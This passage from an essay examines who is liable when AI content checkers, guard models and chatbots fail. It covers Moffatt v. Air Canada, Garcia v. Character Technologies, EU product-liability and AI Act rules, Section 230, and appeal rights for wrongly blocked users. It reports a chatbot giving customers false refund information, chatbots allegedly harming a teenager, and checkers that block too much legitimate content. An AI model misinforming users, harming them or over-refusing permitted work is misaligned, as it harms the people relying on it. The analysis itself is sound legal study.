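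It is fair to blame the editor only if the editor had the relevant documents, enough time to read them and the authority to stop the page. The editor had all three here, with one flagged sentence to check and a recording of a few minutes, provided the sentence could have been held for the next issue. The need for authority is easy to overlook. In the Tumbler Ridge case, some of the OpenAI employees who reviewed the account recommended calling the police but didn't have the authority to make that decision.

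### Calling the checker an "ethics agent"

The magazine might reply to the businessperson that its "ethics agent" had approved the sentence. Air Canada tried a similar defence. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that said the opposite. The airline refused a refund.

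In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, since customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

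The Air Canada decision was a small-claims ruling that doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning applies easily to a checker. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, took a similar view of federal hacking law, treating a person and not the AI agent as the one who gains access to a computer, Techdirt reports. It can still be hard to decide which person that is.

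An ethics agent can't pay damages or be fired, so calling it one doesn't shift responsibility away from people. The name could even increase what the magazine owes. Readers who see "approved by our ethics agent" may expect a higher standard, and an editor may hesitate to overrule a component with that title. A plain name such as "accusation checker" gives readers and editors a clearer idea of what the component does.

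### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Garcia (2025) gave the US Senate a copy of the order in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*.

Conway assumed, as judges must at that stage, that the complaint's factual allegations were true. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also found that the defendants had a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. On that reasoning, a missing or badly designed checker could be a product defect even when the law protects the words it should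 have stopped.

The order also let claims go forward against Google, which supplied technology and computing power but didn't run the app. One theory treats Google as the maker of a defective component. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that this theory could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what other companies build with it. He also calls the distinction between an app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what the app does.

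Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case in January 2026, so no appeal court will rule on these questions in it, according to The Indian Express, which adds that Kentucky is pursuing its own suit against Character.AI. The order remains influential, but it decided only whether the case could proceed and didn't address whether anyone was liable.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still cover earlier products.

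The directive would not help the businessperson. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data that isn't used professionally, but not damage to reputation. Under its recitals, privacy violations and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves, and information isn't a product.

It could matter if the magazine offers readers an assistant under its own name. Suppose the assistant explains how to make one of the businessperson's explosives, the guard model passes the answer, and a reader loses a hand. The magazine counts as the assistant's manufacturer because it put its name on the product. The guard model is a component, so its maker may be liable too. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and a guard model sold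 to stop dangerous instructions fits that description. The reader might not win, because the magazine could argue that the harm came from information, which raises the same question about design and content as *Garcia*.

Several other rules affect how the magazine and its supplier divide responsibility:

- The injured reader can claim the full amount from either company if both are liable, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the reader.
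- The component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the other company's design or instructions. A vendor could use this defence if the magazine's policy told the guard model to allow the answer.
- If the magazine has to disclose evidence and fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the magazine can try to disprove it.
- A manufacturer that integrates free software from a non-commercial developer may be liable for its defects, while the developer is not.

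Under the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Strict liability can therefore compensate an injured reader even where Matthias's responsibility gap means that nobody deserves blame.

EU directives take effect through national laws, and not all of these are ready. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by early December. In the UK, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October that software and AI should count as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), so UK law has not changed. The European Commission withdrew a separate planned directive on AI liability in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's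 *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce and does not give victims a claim for damages. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed some of its dates in July 2026. These are the ones most relevant to a checker, drawn from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026):

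| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Users must learn that they are talking to an AI system; deployers must disclose deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August must mark their output in a machine-readable form |
| 2 December 2027 | Most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, start to apply |
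| 2 August 2028 | The same rules reach AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

A checker for magazine articles probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. If it were, Article 26 would require the magazine to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That is a good rule for the magazine to adopt anyway, because it makes a moral crumple zone less likely, where a person is blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over it.

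Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a publisher that sells in the EU to disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Approval by an LLM agent doesn't count as human review, so a magazine that relies on the exemption needs a record of who read the article.

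### US disputes over immunity and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. It is unlikely to cover an article that the magazine's own generator wrote. The analytics firm Moody's notes that defendants in AI cases have generally not relied on Section 230, probably because their systems help create the content.

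Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, compares two rulings that one judge issued on the same day in March 2026. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written parts of the advertisements, and the judge refused Meta immunity. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the case. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June because federal securities law barred their claims.

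Blocking a user's post is legally safer for a platform than rewriting it. Section 230 shields good-faith moderation, but Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* warns that a platform may lose protection when it uses generative AI to revise content. A checker that changes "was convicted" to "faced allegations" in a reader's comment could make the platform partly responsible for the new wording.

Even a company with a good immunity argument may face a long case. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) reports that in August the Ninth Circuit refused to let Meta immediately appeal a lower court's denial of immunity.

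A separate dispute is whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI from suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replies that free speech doesn't shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits.

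Conway was "not prepared" to hold that Character.AI's output was speech at that stage of the *Garcia* case. She relied partly on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed checkers. Barrett thought an algorithm expresses its owner's choice when it carries out the owner's decision to exclude a certain message. She was less sure this holds when a company asks a language model to remove "hateful" content and lets the model determine what counts as hateful. If courts follow this reasoning, a checker's verdicts would have a better claim to protection as speech under a detailed policy like D1 than under a one-line instruction, because a person made the choices.

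An August 2026 ruling supports the same conclusion. According to the second part of Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, Judge Edward Davila held that feeds built from users' own preferences weren't the platforms' speech, and contrasted them with the moral judgements in the platforms' guidelines. But the case concerned a law on addictive feeds for minors, so it is only indirect evidence of how courts will treat AI checkers.

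### How a checker helps and harms its operator in court

A checker's records can show that the magazine took care, and the same records can show that it knew about a problem. Their effect depends on what the claimant has to prove:

| Claim | How careful checking helps | How an ignored flag hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It is evidence of reasonable care | It shows that the harm was foreseeable |
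| Helping someone else's wrongdoing (US) | It suggests good faith | It may prove actual knowledge, which the claimant needs |
| EU product liability | It doesn't excuse a defect, but test results may show that the product was safe | It is evidence of a defect |
| Defamation in England, with a public-interest defence | It supports the publisher's claim of a reasonable belief that publication was in the public interest | It makes that belief look unreasonable |

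In the *Garcia* order, Conway held that reports by Google's own researchers on the dangers of its language models could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. She compared the reports to a bank's internal investigation of a customer who was running a Ponzi scheme. Goldman objects that a court at that stage can't consider what a company later did to fix the problem. A company should therefore keep records of the fix in the same file as the warning, so that both are available if the case goes further.

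This gives companies a reason to look less closely. US courts created a similar incentive in the 1990s. In 1991, a federal court held that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable for defamatory material that it hadn't reviewed and had no reason to know about. In 1995, a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened messages with software that looked for offensive words. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, largely to remove this penalty for moderation. Some of the penalty may return if Section 230 doesn't cover text that an AI company's own model writes. An early sign is the claim over users' infringement in the song lyrics case, which relied partly on Anthropic's guardrails.

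Broad liability could also make companies block too much. The free-speech organisation FIRE cites a case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, fearing that authors would stop writing about anything risky. FIRE argues that AI developers have even more reason for caution than newspapers, because they can't read every sentence before a user sees it, so they may block whole subjects. This is a serious objection to strict liability for a general chatbot's advice, but it applies much less to the magazine, which can read its profile before printing it.

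Refusing to monitor doesn't reliably protect a company from liability. When Meta answered in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, the judge wrote that Meta "does not now get to claim it had no idea". Goldman finds this superficial, because the judge didn't explain when a review by software counts as the company's knowledge. But a company can also be liable without any log. Conway based the duty of care on a foreseeable risk, and Air Canada lost partly because it produced so little evidence. The EU's presumption also penalises a company that withholds records it has.

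An invented calculation shows when monitoring pays. Suppose that without a checker, the magazine would print all 100 harmful passages in a year, and each would add one unit of expected liability. With the checker, an undetected passage still adds one unit, but a flagged passage that the magazine prints adds three, because the log proves that it had a warning. Then

liability = misses + 3 × (harmful passages printed despite a flag).

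The three editing habits described earlier give very different results:

| How the editor works | Misses | Printed despite a flag | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reads every flagged passage | 10 | 9 | 37 |
| Accepts half of the flags unread | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Dismisses half of the flags unread | 10 | 50 | 160 |

The checker increases liability only if the magazine prints more than 30 of the 90 harmful passages the checker flags. The argument that liability deters monitoring is therefore weak for a company that acts on its flags, but strong for one that wants a checker only for appearances. The argument also holds for research into dangers that a company doesn't yet know how to fix, because the company learns of the danger as soon as it is reported, while the fix may take years. A narrow legal protection could help there by preventing claimants from using the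 company's decision to look for dangers as evidence, while still allowing evidence that it found one and did nothing.

Accepting half of the flags unread looks best in this calculation because the 109 acceptable passages it stops add nothing to the magazine's liability. Ignoring those passages is a flaw, and the law has the same flaw. People harmed by a miss can often sue, but people harmed by a wrongful block usually can't, so a magazine that follows only its legal incentives will block too much.

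### What wrongly blocked people are owed

In the US, users of online services have few general rights against a mistaken block. EU law gives some users more. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking the law or the service's terms must usually give the user a statement of reasons that covers the facts, the rule, whether automation played a part and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires larger platforms to let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and the platforms may not use software alone to decide those complaints.

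These rules protect people who post content on a service. They probably don't cover a chatbot's refusal to answer or a magazine's internal cuts. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can help in a few of these remaining cases. It restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Losing an account needed for work might qualify, but a single refused answer probably wouldn't.

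People can't object to a block they don't know about, so notice has to come first, whatever the law requires. The magazine should tell the reporter about every cut and ask the reporter to tell the source. The reason should be specific enough to answer. The pensioner can't act on "Your contribution did not meet our standards", but will know how to get the sentence printed in the next issue if told "we need a signed statement confirming what is on your recording". For weapons or child abuse material, a service may have to withhold details that would help someone evade the checker, but it can still name the category and explain how to appeal.

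The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and who can change the rule as well as the verdict. If the deputy editor restores the pensioner's sentence but leaves D1 unchanged, the checker will block the next recording too. A magazine can manage this work. If one in ten of the 198 false alarms in the invented year led to an appeal and each took an hour, the deputy editor would spend about 20 hours on them. Large services have a harder task, but appeals correct errors there too. Anthropic overturned more than a tenth of the bans that people appealed in early 2026.

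### Duties, owners and records

Each duty needs one named person, because when a duty belongs to "the team", it is hard to hold anyone responsible for it (the problem of many hands). The magazine should write the person's name beside each job title in the table below and name a deputy to cover holidays. The person must also have the time and authority to do the job, or they may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

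The magazine has to balance its need for evidence against the privacy of the people in its logs. In England, claimants normally have one year to sue for defamation. The EU directive allows three years from when the injured person learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with a general limit of ten years. The magazine could keep test results and policy versions for ten years, since they contain little personal data, and delete drafts and source files sooner unless a dispute is likely.

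| Duty | Owner | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the generator and checker | Head of technology | Versions, vendors' test results, known faults and contract terms |
| Report faults and updates to the magazine | Named contact at each vendor | Date of each notice and what changed |
| Write and revise the legal entries in the policy | Head of legal | Dated versions and the reason for each change |
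| Write and revise the ethical entries | Editor-in-chief | Dated versions and the reason for each change |
| Test the system before launch and after each change | Test lead, who does not report to the head of technology | Test cases, misses, false alarms and the decision to launch |
| Complete the source file | Reporter | Documents, recordings and any conflict between them |
| Decide on flagged passages | Commissioning editor | The original flag, the editor's own verdict, the reason and the time spent |
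| Overrule a lawyer's objection | Editor-in-chief | The objection, the reason for overruling it and the date |
| Check a sample of passages that the checker passed | Outside lawyer | How the lawyer drew the sample, the misses found and what the magazine changed |
| Answer complaints about published articles | Readers' editor | The complaint, the evidence, the finding and any correction |
| Tell people about blocks and hear their appeals | Deputy editor, who takes no part in the original decisions | The notice, the reasons, the result and any change to the policy |
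| Control access to logs and delete them on time | Data protection officer | Access records, deletion dates and any order to preserve evidence |
| Suspend the checker or stop publication after a serious failure | Managing editor | What failed, who decided, which articles it affected and when normal service resumed |
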